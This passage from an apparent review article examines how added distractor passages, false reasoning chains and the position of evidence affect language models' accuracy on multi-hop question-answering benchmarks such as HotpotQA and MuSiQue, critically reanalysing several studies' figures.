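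Linked passages did more damage than unlinked ones to three of the four language models, but the difference was large only for Llama-2-13B. Unlinked passages did more damage to GPT-3.5, by 1.4 points, which is too little to mean much. Averaged over the four models, linked passages lowered scores by 18.9 points and unlinked ones by 15.5. Passages that formed no complete false chain therefore did about four fifths as much damage as those that did, though the two groups again contain different questions. These results suggest that most of the difficulty comes from near-miss passages, which fit the question except for one detail, although Bhuiya and colleagues stress the false reasoning paths.

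Another of their comparisons gives more support to the idea that language models follow the hops. In this one, all the invented passages come from the second hop, so each offers a wrong final answer and none offers a wrong linking entity. If models simply picked the passage that looked most like the end of the question, this should have hurt them more than the usual mixture. The Longformer did lose more, 23.7 points against 19.9 with the usual mixture, but the four language models all lost less, about 12 points on average against nearly 18. Both passages about the wrong arena and passages about the wrong number of seats misled them, which could only happen if they were using information about the first hop.

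### The older tests on the same models

Bhuiya and colleagues also ran AddDoc on three of these models, using 2,000 of its altered questions. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 with ordinary distractors and 51.7 with decoys, Mixtral stayed at 58.0, and Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6. AddDoc had lowered the 2019 networks' scores by up to 16 points, but it did not lower the scores of these models. The decoys may even have been less distracting than the ordinary distractors they replaced, which a search had selected for their similarity to the question.

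Language models ignored the AddDoc decoys, which share words with the question but have no connection to the rest of the context. Second-hop passages written by GPT-4 have a similar purpose, yet they lowered the scores of all four language models by between 8 and 16 points. The difference must lie mainly in how the passages are written. AddDoc swaps words in an existing text without regard for whether the result makes sense, whereas GPT-4 writes a coherent passage around a small change to the question.

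The DiRe probe, by contrast, still found signs of shortcuts. Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1 on HotpotQA questions with the linking passage missing, against 68.7 with the full context. It kept nearly two thirds of its score, not far below the three quarters of XLNet's score that Trivedi and colleagues had attributed to disconnected reasoning. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models use shortcuts in HotpotQA without having trained on it. Memory may account for part of the remaining score, however, and they report no run without any context that would measure this.

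The 68.7 is also a reason for caution about small differences between the study's experiments. Elsewhere in the study, Llama-2-13B's undisturbed F1 on HotpotQA questions was 50.8, 50.3, 45.8 and 42.7, depending on the sample and the prompt, so the drops are meaningful only within one experiment.

The 42.7 comes from a third test, in which the model answered 1,000 questions and each of their two hops separately. It scored 74.3 on the first hops and 69.3 on the second. If an F1 above 0.5 counts as correct, the outcomes were as follows:

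| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whole question and both hops right | 41.4% |
| Whole question right, at least one hop wrong | 10.7% |
| Whole question wrong, both hops right | 25.0% |

About a fifth of the correct answers came without the model getting both hops right. For the models that an earlier group had trained on HotpotQA, that share was close to half. Llama-2-13B more often had the opposite problem, where it could find both facts but not combine them.

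### Chains grounded in a knowledge source

GPT-4 made up the contents of these false chains. *FalseCoTQA* (2025), by Julien Serbanescu and colleagues, instead grounds its false chains in a knowledge source, and one version of the benchmark adds them to questions from MuSiQue. Tao and colleagues found that current models did much worse on this benchmark, averaging 63.8% accuracy on 300 of its questions, compared with 87.8% on 300 from Bhuiya and colleagues.

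MuSiQue questions are harder than HotpotQA questions for most models, but that probably isn't the reason, because the same three models averaged 87.4% on a different sample of ordinary MuSiQue questions. The added chains may be more convincing. They may also have left some questions without a single right answer, and accuracy alone can't separate these explanations.

### Whether the question still has one answer

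If an added passage gives the question a second correct answer and a model chooses it, its answer is not an error. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of their altered examples and found no decoy that contradicted the original answer. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 examples in which an ordinary word had changed and removed 13 that each had at least one contradictory invented passage. They also read 100 of the 547 examples with a changed name and found no contradictions, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

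Ordinary words probably fail more often because a substitute can mean nearly the same thing in context. For example, "playoff" is close to "home" because a team plays some of its playoff games at home. A reader who knows this might reasonably wonder which arena the question means, although the true passage states outright where the home games took place.

Bhuiya and colleagues then gave 49 questions to five people with at least a college education. The participants didn't have to read ten passages. They got only the relevant lines from the true and the invented passages, and chose from four or five options. They could also report that the two sources contradicted each other, which counted as a wrong answer. The results depend on how one counts:

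- The average participant was right 70.6% of the time.
- A scoring rule that gave most of the credit for clear majorities produced 84.6%.
- At least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions, which is 47 of the 49.

On five of the questions, two out of five participants reported a contradiction, and no question had more than two reports. Bhuiya and colleagues reread those five questions and found a real contradiction in one.

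They conclude that the invented passages are not a problem for people, which seems too strong. A typical participant got almost three in ten questions wrong on a multiple-choice test with the relevant lines already picked out, and some said that finding the answer was "a bit tricky". The 95.9% shows only that nearly every question was answerable by someone. Nobody answered the same questions without the invented lines, so the study can't show how many mistakes were due to those lines and how many to inattention.

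Contradictions can't explain much of the drop in the older models. If they made 3% of the questions invalid, they would account for at most 3 points of a 12- to 25-point loss. They matter more for GPT-4, which lost only 7 points with two invented passages, and more still for current models, which make so few errors that a handful of bad questions could account for a good share of them.

### Whether a drop proves that models skip hops

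With AddDoc, a wrong answer is fairly good evidence of a skipped hop. Nothing connects Sachin Warrier with Valencia Street Circuit, so a system that had first worked out his employer would have no reason to answer "Delhi". The 2019 networks often gave such answers, so they must have been relying on the last part of the question. But this evidence concerns the altered context, since four near-copies of a supporting passage might confuse a system that does use the first hop when there is only one candidate.

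When the false chain is complete, a wrong answer no longer shows that the model took a shortcut. A model that answers "Jonathan Fields" to the Spy Hunter question may have gone straight to the passage about a 2003 remake, which would be a shortcut. Or it may have identified Road Blaster from the description and then looked up who remade it. In that case it made both hops, combining two passages, but overlooked that Atari, not Bally Midway, developed Road Blaster.

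The answer "Jonathan Fields" is the same either way, and Bhuiya and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers were the planted ones. In their comparisons between types of passage, misleading information about the first hop hurt the language models, which points towards carelessness. The Longformer looks more like the 2019 networks. The hop-by-hop test shows that Llama-2-13B skipped hops on some questions, but that test didn't include any false chains.

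Tao and colleagues make a related argument, that added noise can make a benchmark harder without making it a better test of whether a model needs every hop. In their own experiment, the effect of false chains depended heavily on the model. They took MuSiQue questions with rewritten evidence and added complete false chains leading to wrong answers. Six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from an average of 58.8% to 19.5%, while three current models fell only from 93.0% to 82.8%.

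The smaller fall means that current models are much better at checking which path fits the question, but it doesn't show that they need the whole true path. A model might answer "Adam Dawes" with the Road Blaster passages present because it remembers that Dawes remade Spy Hunter, in which case the false chain didn't test its reading. Deleting the Spy Hunter passage and keeping the Road Blaster passages would be a better test. The false chain would then be the only complete one in the context, so a model that still answered "Adam Dawes" could not have reached that answer by following the text.

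## Adding related and irrelevant passages to long contexts

Bhuiya and colleagues replaced ordinary distractors with their false chains, so the context stayed at ten passages. A system that searches the web may give a model hundreds of passages, most of them useless. Adding that many passages makes the context longer, increases the number of separate documents, and brings in some documents that resemble the evidence. For the Spy Hunter question, a thousand passages about botany would mostly add length, while ten passages about other arcade games would mostly add documents that resemble the evidence. An experiment can show that one of these changes lowered accuracy only if it holds the other two constant.

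### A fixed length and a varying share of hard distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held context length fixed and varied how closely the added text was related to the question. Their contexts ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and contained one supporting passage and many distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. Some were hard distractors, which are on the question's topic but do not contain its answer. These came from a word-matching search of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed any that gave the answer away. The rest of the context was either one repeated filler text ("The grass is green. The sky is blue") or random Wikipedia passages. Each setting used 200 questions from one of four datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which have single-hop questions, and HotpotQA.

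Accuracy fell steeply as the first few hard distractors went in, then levelled off. Gao and colleagues measure this with a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with the repeated filler and 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors caused more than half of the total loss in accuracy. The paper reports a ratio of 0.58, but its accuracy figures for that setting (68.0%, 45.5% and 32.5%) give 0.63. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the ratio would be 0.1.

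The next table shows accuracy in per cent at 128,000 tokens. With 200 questions per setting, differences of a few points could be chance.

| Dataset and model | Repeated filler only | Repeated filler, 10% hard | Random passages only | Random passages, 10% hard | Hard distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 72.5 | 82.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
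| Natural Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 |

The Natural Questions results match the paper's title. Random passages did little harm to two of the three models, and making a tenth of the passages hard distractors then did a lot. On HotpotQA, random passages alone lowered the models' scores by 21 to 44 points, and replacing all of them with hard distractors lowered scores by at most another 6. The steep first drop on HotpotQA therefore appears only in comparison with the repeated filler, which any model can ignore. Once a HotpotQA context is full of real passages, it hardly matters whether they are on the topic of the question.

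A single-hop question usually shares several words with the passage that answers it, which makes that passage easy to distinguish from unrelated ones. The passage that answers a two-hop question may share very few words with the question. The Highway Pursuit passage, for example, never mentions Bally Midway. A model can find that passage by elimination when the rest of the context is filler, but finding it among a thousand random passages is much harder.

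The table also roughly separates the effect of context length from that of the number of passages. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.5% on HotpotQA with 4,000 tokens of the repeated filler and 90.0% with 128,000, so length alone did not lower its accuracy. With random passages, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 69.0% over the same range. The smaller models did lose accuracy as the filler grew, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.5 points.

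### One supporting passage or two

Gao and colleagues describe every item as a question, an answer and one gold passage from which the answer can be derived, and they make no exception for HotpotQA. GPT-4o mini, which also judged the answers, received a single gold document too. If these descriptions are literal, the HotpotQA items lacked one of their two supporting passages.

Gao and colleagues may have included both supporting passages for each HotpotQA question, though they never mention a second one. Their four datasets are also part of HELMET, a set of tests for long contexts, and they used HELMET's method of judging answers. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) reports that the HotpotQA items in a suite derived from HELMET contain both passages, so Gao and colleagues' items would too if they reused HELMET's. The high scores with the repeated filler don't show whether both passages were present,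 because people and models can answer many HotpotQA questions with one supporting paragraph missing.

If the second evidence passage was missing, the HotpotQA results partly measure the effect of deleting evidence, and the hard distractors may have restored it. The passage for the first hop usually shares words with the question but doesn't contain the answer, so a search on the question would tend to find it and the check for leaked answers would not remove it. It would then count as a hard distractor, although it is evidence. This could be another reason why hard distractors did no more harm than random passages.

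### Why the first few do the most damage

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by how a model divides its attention. When a model is about to write its answer, each of its attention heads (the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) gives every token in the context a raw score, called a logit. The head then applies the softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum to get weights that add up to 1.

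Suppose that all tokens in the supporting passage have the same logit, and that tokens in a distractor fall short of it by some margin Δ. Each distractor token then gets e^−Δ times the weight of an evidence token. Adding up all the weights gives the share of attention that goes to the supporting passage:

share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

- The 1 in the denominator is the weight of the supporting passage itself, which serves as the unit.
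- p is the share of the distractor text that is hard, from 0 to 1.
- a = N·e^−Δₑ is the total weight the distractors would have if they were all easy. N is how many times longer the distractor text is than the supporting passage, and Δₑ is the margin for easy text.
- b = N·e^−Δₕ is the same total if they were all hard, with the smaller margin Δₕ.
- c is the weight of everything else, such as the instructions.

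The paper prints the number of distractor tokens where N stands here, but the derivation needs the ratio of the two lengths.

If there are 100 distractors, each as long as the supporting passage, with a margin of 8 for easy ones and 1 for hard ones, and c is ignored, then a is about 0.034 and b is about 36.8.

| Hard distractors out of 100 | Denominator | Attention on the supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
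| 0 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4.71 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 37.8 | 0.03 |

Each swap of an easy distractor for a hard one adds about 0.37 to the denominator, which is a large change when the denominator is near 1 and a trivial one when it is near 37. The second derivative of the share with respect to p is 2(b − a)² divided by the cube of the denominator. This is always positive, so the curve flattens as p grows, whatever the margins are.

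To see whether real margins look like this, Gao and colleagues measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, in the 1–2% of heads that attended most strongly to the supporting passage. They chose the heads on 50 questions and measured the margins on 150 others. The margin was 7 to 10 for easy filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors, and the average gap between the two was 5.83. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one hard token gets about as much attention as 340 easy ones. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they get about 97% of the attention given to distractors.

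This explains the attention well, but it explains the answers less well. Dividing all the logits by 0.9 before the softmax widens every margin. In the example above, that would raise the supporting passage's share of attention at 10% hard distractors from 0.21 to 0.23. When Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They attribute the drop to the model having been trained without the change, which is plausible, but the result also means that giving the evidence a larger share of attention isn't enough to improve accuracy.

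Accuracy could also level off because models remember the answers to some of these questions, which is unrelated to attention. Their scores can't fall much below what they would get with no passages, but Gao and colleagues don't report that baseline. The formula also includes only one piece of evidence, whereas a two-hop question needs the model to attend to the linking passage and then to the one with the answer.

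### Removing distractors again

Filtering search results makes the context both cleaner and shorter. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these two benefits with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One filter started from about 131,000 tokens, of which 80% were hard distractors and the rest random passages. It removed hard distractors, roughly 20,000 tokens at a time, until 27,000 tokens remained and only 3% were hard. The other started from the opposite mixture and removed random passages, ending with 97% hard distractors.

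Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way until the context was down to about 47,000 tokens. Removing the hard distractors gave an advantage only in the final step. In a third test, the experimenters shrank the context while keeping the hard share fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three curves largely overlapped. They conclude that filtering usually helps because it shortens the context.

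That conclusion holds for filters that leave in many hard distractors. Before the last step, hard distractors made up at least 20% of every context in both experiments. The curve is already flat at that share, so the formula predicts almost no difference between those contexts. A filter that cut the share below a few per cent would reach the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues accept this, but call it an idealised case that real systems rarely reach. They advise keeping hard distractors out in the first place.

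Search tools make distracting passages hard to avoid. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) scored irrelevant passages by how badly they mislead a model. The score was the probability that the model answered a question when it was given only that passage and told to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The irrelevant passages that a search ranked highest also had the highest scores, and re-sorting the results with a second model made the top few even more distracting. Passages with higher scores also lowered accuracy more when they appeared next to a passage that contained the answer.

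Their questions are single-hop. The score would need changing for multi-hop questions, because a passage that supplies only the linking entity doesn't contain the answer and would look like a distractor. Results for long contexts built from real searches agree with theirs, at least in direction. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues filled contexts with ranked results from several kinds of search over Wikipedia, and the ten models they tested performed considerably worse as the context grew.

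### Fewer documents in the same space

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, changed the number of documents and held the length fixed. They used MuSiQue, where they cut the 20 documents to 15, 10, 8 and finally just the two to four supporting ones, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they went from ten documents down to two. Whenever they dropped a distractor, they lengthened the remaining documents with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles, so that the total stayed the same and the evidence kept roughly its position. (The effect of position is the subject of the next section.)

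With context length unchanged, most of the models scored higher as the number of documents fell, by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which suggests that length was not the only problem. Smaller models showed the same trend more weakly. The Qwen2.5 models were the exception, scoring about the same at every document count.

The experiment rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their resemblance to the question. Levy and colleagues removed distractors that the benchmark's makers had picked because they were close to the question, and replaced them with neighboring text from the passages' articles, which nobody had chosen to be misleading. When only the supporting documents are left, the model also no longer has to pick out the relevant ones. Splitting the same distracting text into more or fewer documents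 would have been a better test of the effect of number.

Levy and colleagues checked whether models were answering from memory by asking the questions with no documents. They were reassured that scores were close to zero, with GPT-4o's F1 at 0.02 on MuSiQue and 0.04 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These scores are hard to reconcile with Jain and Garimella's finding that GPT-4o could answer many of these benchmarks' questions without passages. Random guessing on the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA should by itself produce a score of about 0.25. The models probably declined to answer or replied in a form that earned no credit, so the check doesn't show that they lacked relevant knowledge.

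### Growing the context around a fixed window

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested whether accuracy falls more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones as the context grows. For 200 questions each from SQuAD and HotpotQA, they kept a window of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer. They then placed chunks of text from other questions in front of it until the context reached the target length. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

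| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 2.5 |

The abstract says that accuracy fell nearly twice as much on HotpotQA as on SQuAD. In these figures, it fell about four times as much for GPT-4.1 and ten times as much for GPT-4.1 mini. The relative drops don't match the claim either, since GPT-4.1 lost 47% of its starting score on HotpotQA and 10% on SQuAD.

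The gap is probably weak evidence about reasoning. A 256-token window holds about two HotpotQA paragraphs, and the ten paragraphs come in random order. Because the window was built around the answer, it would usually have cut the other supporting paragraph. SQuAD questions need only the text around the answer, so Dhara and Sheth were comparing questions with their evidence intact against questions that had mostly lost half of it. A model can still guess the right name from the surviving paragraph when the context contains little else, but guessing gets harder as added text brings in more plausible names. This may also explain the effect of random passages on HotpotQA in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

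Dhara and Sheth propose an explanation based on attention. If every token gets an equal share, a window of s tokens in a context of L tokens gets s/L, and the chance of completing k steps is proportional to (s/L)^k. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens would then cut the chance to an eighth for one hop and to a sixty-fourth for two. The measured drops were smaller, at most a tenth on SQuAD and about half on HotpotQA. The assumption of equal shares is the weak point, since Gao and colleagues measured a 340-fold difference between two kinds of distractor.

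### Unrelated text against text that looks relevant

Tests on larger reasoning models distinguish more clearly between adding related and irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyBench, which asks each of 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, including MuSiQue, under four conditions: no distractors, random documents, an unrelated chat history, and "hard negatives", text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it.

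The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score over the 11 datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. That average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and the model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. The other six models' harmonic means fell by between 30% and 44%.

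On MuSiQue alone, the scores in per cent were as follows:

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

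Adding 100 random documents per question lowered the models' scores by 2 to 15 points, while adding hard negatives lowered them by 13 to 54. The similarity of the added passages to relevant ones therefore did far more harm than their number. Gao and colleagues found the same on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA. The two HotpotQA results don't necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues used contexts perhaps ten times longer, and their HotpotQA items may have lacked a passage.

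The size of the drop is suspicious, though. For MuSiQue and the other search-based datasets, Lee, Jo and colleagues used the hard negatives that came with the benchmark. On MuSiQue these would be the ordinary distractors, which are already present in every full-context test on that dataset. Yun and colleagues got an F1 of 74 from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original MuSiQue questions, probably with those distractors present. A score of 37.4% is hard to reconcile with that, especially under a scoring rule that counts a question as correct if any of several attempts succeeds. The set-ups must differ somehow, but Lee, Jo and colleagues don't describe their MuSiQue contexts in enough detail to show how.

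Lee, Jo and colleagues also trained three of the models to handle added passages. Their method rewards a model both for the right answer and for quoting the useful part of the context while it reasons. Averaged over all the datasets, this beat rewarding right answers alone in every condition. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, it did so for only one of the three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the other two, rose from 8.1% to 34.3% when rewarded for answers alone and to 30.3% when also rewarded for quoting.

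### Whether more reasoning helps

According to the same paper, models do worse in noisy contexts the more they reason. When questions were sorted into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question, the groups with more similar distractors had lower accuracy and longer chains of thought. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the models apparently used the extra words to work out whether the similar text was relevant.

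This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A misleading passage makes a question harder, and harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing the claim would have required giving a model the same question and distractor with different limits on its reasoning.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) did vary the reasoning allowance, and its results point the other way, though with a different kind of noise. It put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced the effect of these words on its answers, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step also helped. This finding and the earlier one could both be right, because reasoning may help a model set aside obviously useless text but also lead it to rely on text that only looks useful. Nobody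 has yet run a controlled version with hard distractors and multi-hop questions.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Tao and colleagues' control deletions flipped some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while average accuracy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in such flips.

To measure the flips, they estimated how often the model answered each question correctly, using 20 attempts with no added text and two attempts with each of ten different nonsense texts. Δᵢ is the change in this success rate for question i. The average of all the Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy, and instability is the average of their absolute values. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 40% on one question and rises from 20% to 70% on another, the change in accuracy across the two is zero, but the instability is 50 percentage points. A third measure,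 worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffered most.

Repeated attempts differ even when nothing has changed, so some instability would appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance instability by comparing batches of the no-text attempts with one another, then subtracted it. The table shows their results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The models used little or no extended reasoning.

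| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its success rate fell by about 20 points on a tenth of the questions. Changes on individual questions were uncorrelated between models, so a benchmark's makers couldn't remove the fragile questions in advance. Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to produce some of the effect. Success rates were somewhat more likely to change, up or down, on questions where the model was unsure to begin with.

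None of the four datasets in the study is multi-hop, but the correction for chance matters for multi-hop tests too. Some of the flips that Tao and colleagues counted on MuSiQue may have been ordinary variation between attempts, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

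## Where the evidence sits and the weakest-link experiments

When added passages lower a model's accuracy on a two-hop question, the model may have failed to find the evidence, or it may have found both supporting passages and failed to combine them. The wrong answer may look the same in both cases. In the Spy Hunter example, a model could overlook the Highway Pursuit passage, or it could take in both passages without connecting Adam Dawes with the Bally Midway game.

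Moving the evidence around can help separate failures to find facts from failures to combine them. If only the order of the passages changes, the facts to be combined stay the same, so a change in accuracy probably comes from how easily the model finds things in different places. Older models used the start and end of a long context much better than its middle, a tendency called "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, recount that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points on single-hop questions when the supporting passage was in the middle.

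### Two supporting passages among eighteen

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, did this with two supporting passages. They gave five open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) 18 numbered passages per question, divided into beginning, middle and end blocks of six. They used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events.

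One test kept both supporting passages in the same block, with the first at the start and the second one to five places after it. The other test put them in two different blocks at the same position in each, such as fourth in the beginning block and fourth in the middle block.

On MuSiQue, changing the block shifted accuracy by 8.31 points, about four times the 1.87-point shift from changing the distance within a block. The ratio was lower for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 600 of the questions. Its accuracy varied by 6.2 points between blocks and by an average of 2.6 points with distance.

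The split test puts one passage in a good position and the other in a poor one. Ministral-8B scored 29.71% with both passages at the beginning, 18.67% with both in the middle, and 21.54% with one at the beginning and one in the middle. The split score is below the average of the other two (24.19%) and 2.87 points above the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, in which accuracy falls to about the level of the least visible passage. They called it a law in an earlier version of the paper, but the published version limits the claim to their setting of 18 passages in three blocks.

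If a model needs both passages, its score when they are split between the beginning and the middle should fall somewhat below the average of its scores when they are together in either position. Suppose it finds a passage with probability b at the beginning and m in the middle, and each search succeeds or fails independently. Its score is then proportional to b² with both passages at the beginning, m² with both in the middle, and bm when they are split, so the split score should be the geometric mean of the other two. For Ministral-8B, that is √(29.71 × 18.67) = 23.55. The actual split score is 21.54, so independent misses explain only about a quarter of the gap between it and the average of 24.19.

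### The advantage of coming first

The layout of the tests may explain part of the rest. When both passages are in the beginning block, one of them is always the first of the 18. In the split test on MuSiQue, one of them comes first in only one arrangement in six. The table shows how much the first place can matter. It gives EM in per cent on 2,685 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, each a chain of two facts. In the three split columns, the passages are always 12 places apart.

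| Model | Both at the beginning | Both at the end | Split: 1st and 13th | Split: 4th and 16th | Split: 6th and 18th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.56 | 23.30 | 32.51 | 26.07 | 26.37 |
| Ministral-8B | 39.65 | 25.02 | 35.64 | 26.85 | 27.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.25 | 17.55 | 25.70 | 17.84 | 20.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.58 | 34.81 | 39.96 | 35.31 | 35.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.84 | 29.40 | 36.31 | 30.91 | 30.50 |

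When one passage came first in the whole context, every model scored much closer to its better block's level, even though the other passage was near the end. When both passages moved three places later, the scores fell almost to the level of the worse block. On these questions, one very well-placed passage largely made up for the other's bad position, which a strict weakest-link rule doesn't allow. Averaging over all the places in a block hides this effect.

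The weakest-link rule fits MuSiQue better. Zhang and colleagues report that scores on MuSiQue hardly changed with the position of the evidence within a block, and their three-hop questions are a harder test of the rule. With two supporting passages at the start and the third at the end, Ministral-8B scored 9.64%, the same as with all three at the end, compared with 20.87% with all three at the start. Three of the other four models scored within three points of their results for the weaker block. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with split evidence than with all of it in either block.

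### Telling the model where to look

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models were failing to find the evidence by adding a sentence to the prompt. It identified two documents by number as containing the answer and instructed the model to use them as its main reference. If a model can combine the facts once it has their location, this pointer should restore its accuracy. The table shows the gain in points on MuSiQue when both supporting passages are in the same block.

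| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.22 | 11.46 | 11.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 12.12 | 11.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.99 | 8.56 | 8.31 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.73 | 7.83 | 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.07 | 9.49 | 7.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched on | 2.57 | 5.26 | 4.83 |

The pointer's gains in the end block range from 4.83 to 11.49 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drops caused by position are mostly failures to find evidence. They also accept that the pointer does more than make a passage visible, because it narrows the search from 18 passages to two. The first column suggests that this narrowing matters, because the pointer added 4.5 points on average even when the evidence was at the beginning, where it is already easy to find. That is about half of its average gain at the end. The pointer also indicates that the answer needs two documents, which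 could help a model combine them.

Even with the pointer, the models scored lower than they did without distractors. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.45% with only the two supporting passages and 23.28% on average when they were among 18 passages. With the pointer, it regained about 10 of the 17 lost points.

Even with nothing to search through, the model scored only 40.45% EM, so it got about 60% of the questions wrong. Some of that is due to the strictness of EM, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that a softer score would add 8 to 15 points. That still leaves more than 40% of the questions, and failure to find the evidence can't explain many of those. Some will be faulty questions or unnecessary refusals, but others are probably failures to combine the evidence. Difficulty finding the evidence therefore explains much of the harm that added passages do, but much less of the total error.

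Zhang and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-7B as it began its answer, and found that a larger share went to the supporting passages with the pointer. They averaged over 100 questions, favouring those that the pointer had corrected and excluding those it had made wrong, so the result describes cases where the pointer worked. More attention to the evidence also does not always help. When Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen attention towards the evidence, accuracy fell.

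### Pointing to the wrong passages

Pointing a model to the wrong documents shows how much it relies on the instruction. The results are clearest for Qwen2.5-32B on MuSiQue with the evidence split between blocks. The table gives its EM in per cent.

| Blocks with the evidence | No pointer | Both numbers right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning and middle | 30.50 | 46.67 | 35.83 | 14.00 |
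| Beginning and end | 31.67 | 44.67 | 38.00 | 25.17 |
| Middle and end | 31.83 | 43.50 | 39.00 | 27.50 |

A wrong pointer lowered this model's score by 4 to 17 points, although the evidence was still in the context and the question still made clear what to look for. Right and wrong pointers differed by as much as 33 points, far more than any effect of position. The pointer therefore changes which passages the model relies on as well as which ones it attends to. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B's replies grew from about 331 characters to 1,052 when the pointer was wrong, a sign of confusion.

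Giving one correct passage number out of two still helped. Under a strict weakest-link account, naming the harder-to-find passage should help a lot and naming the other should help very little. The table averages the two cases, so it can't test this.

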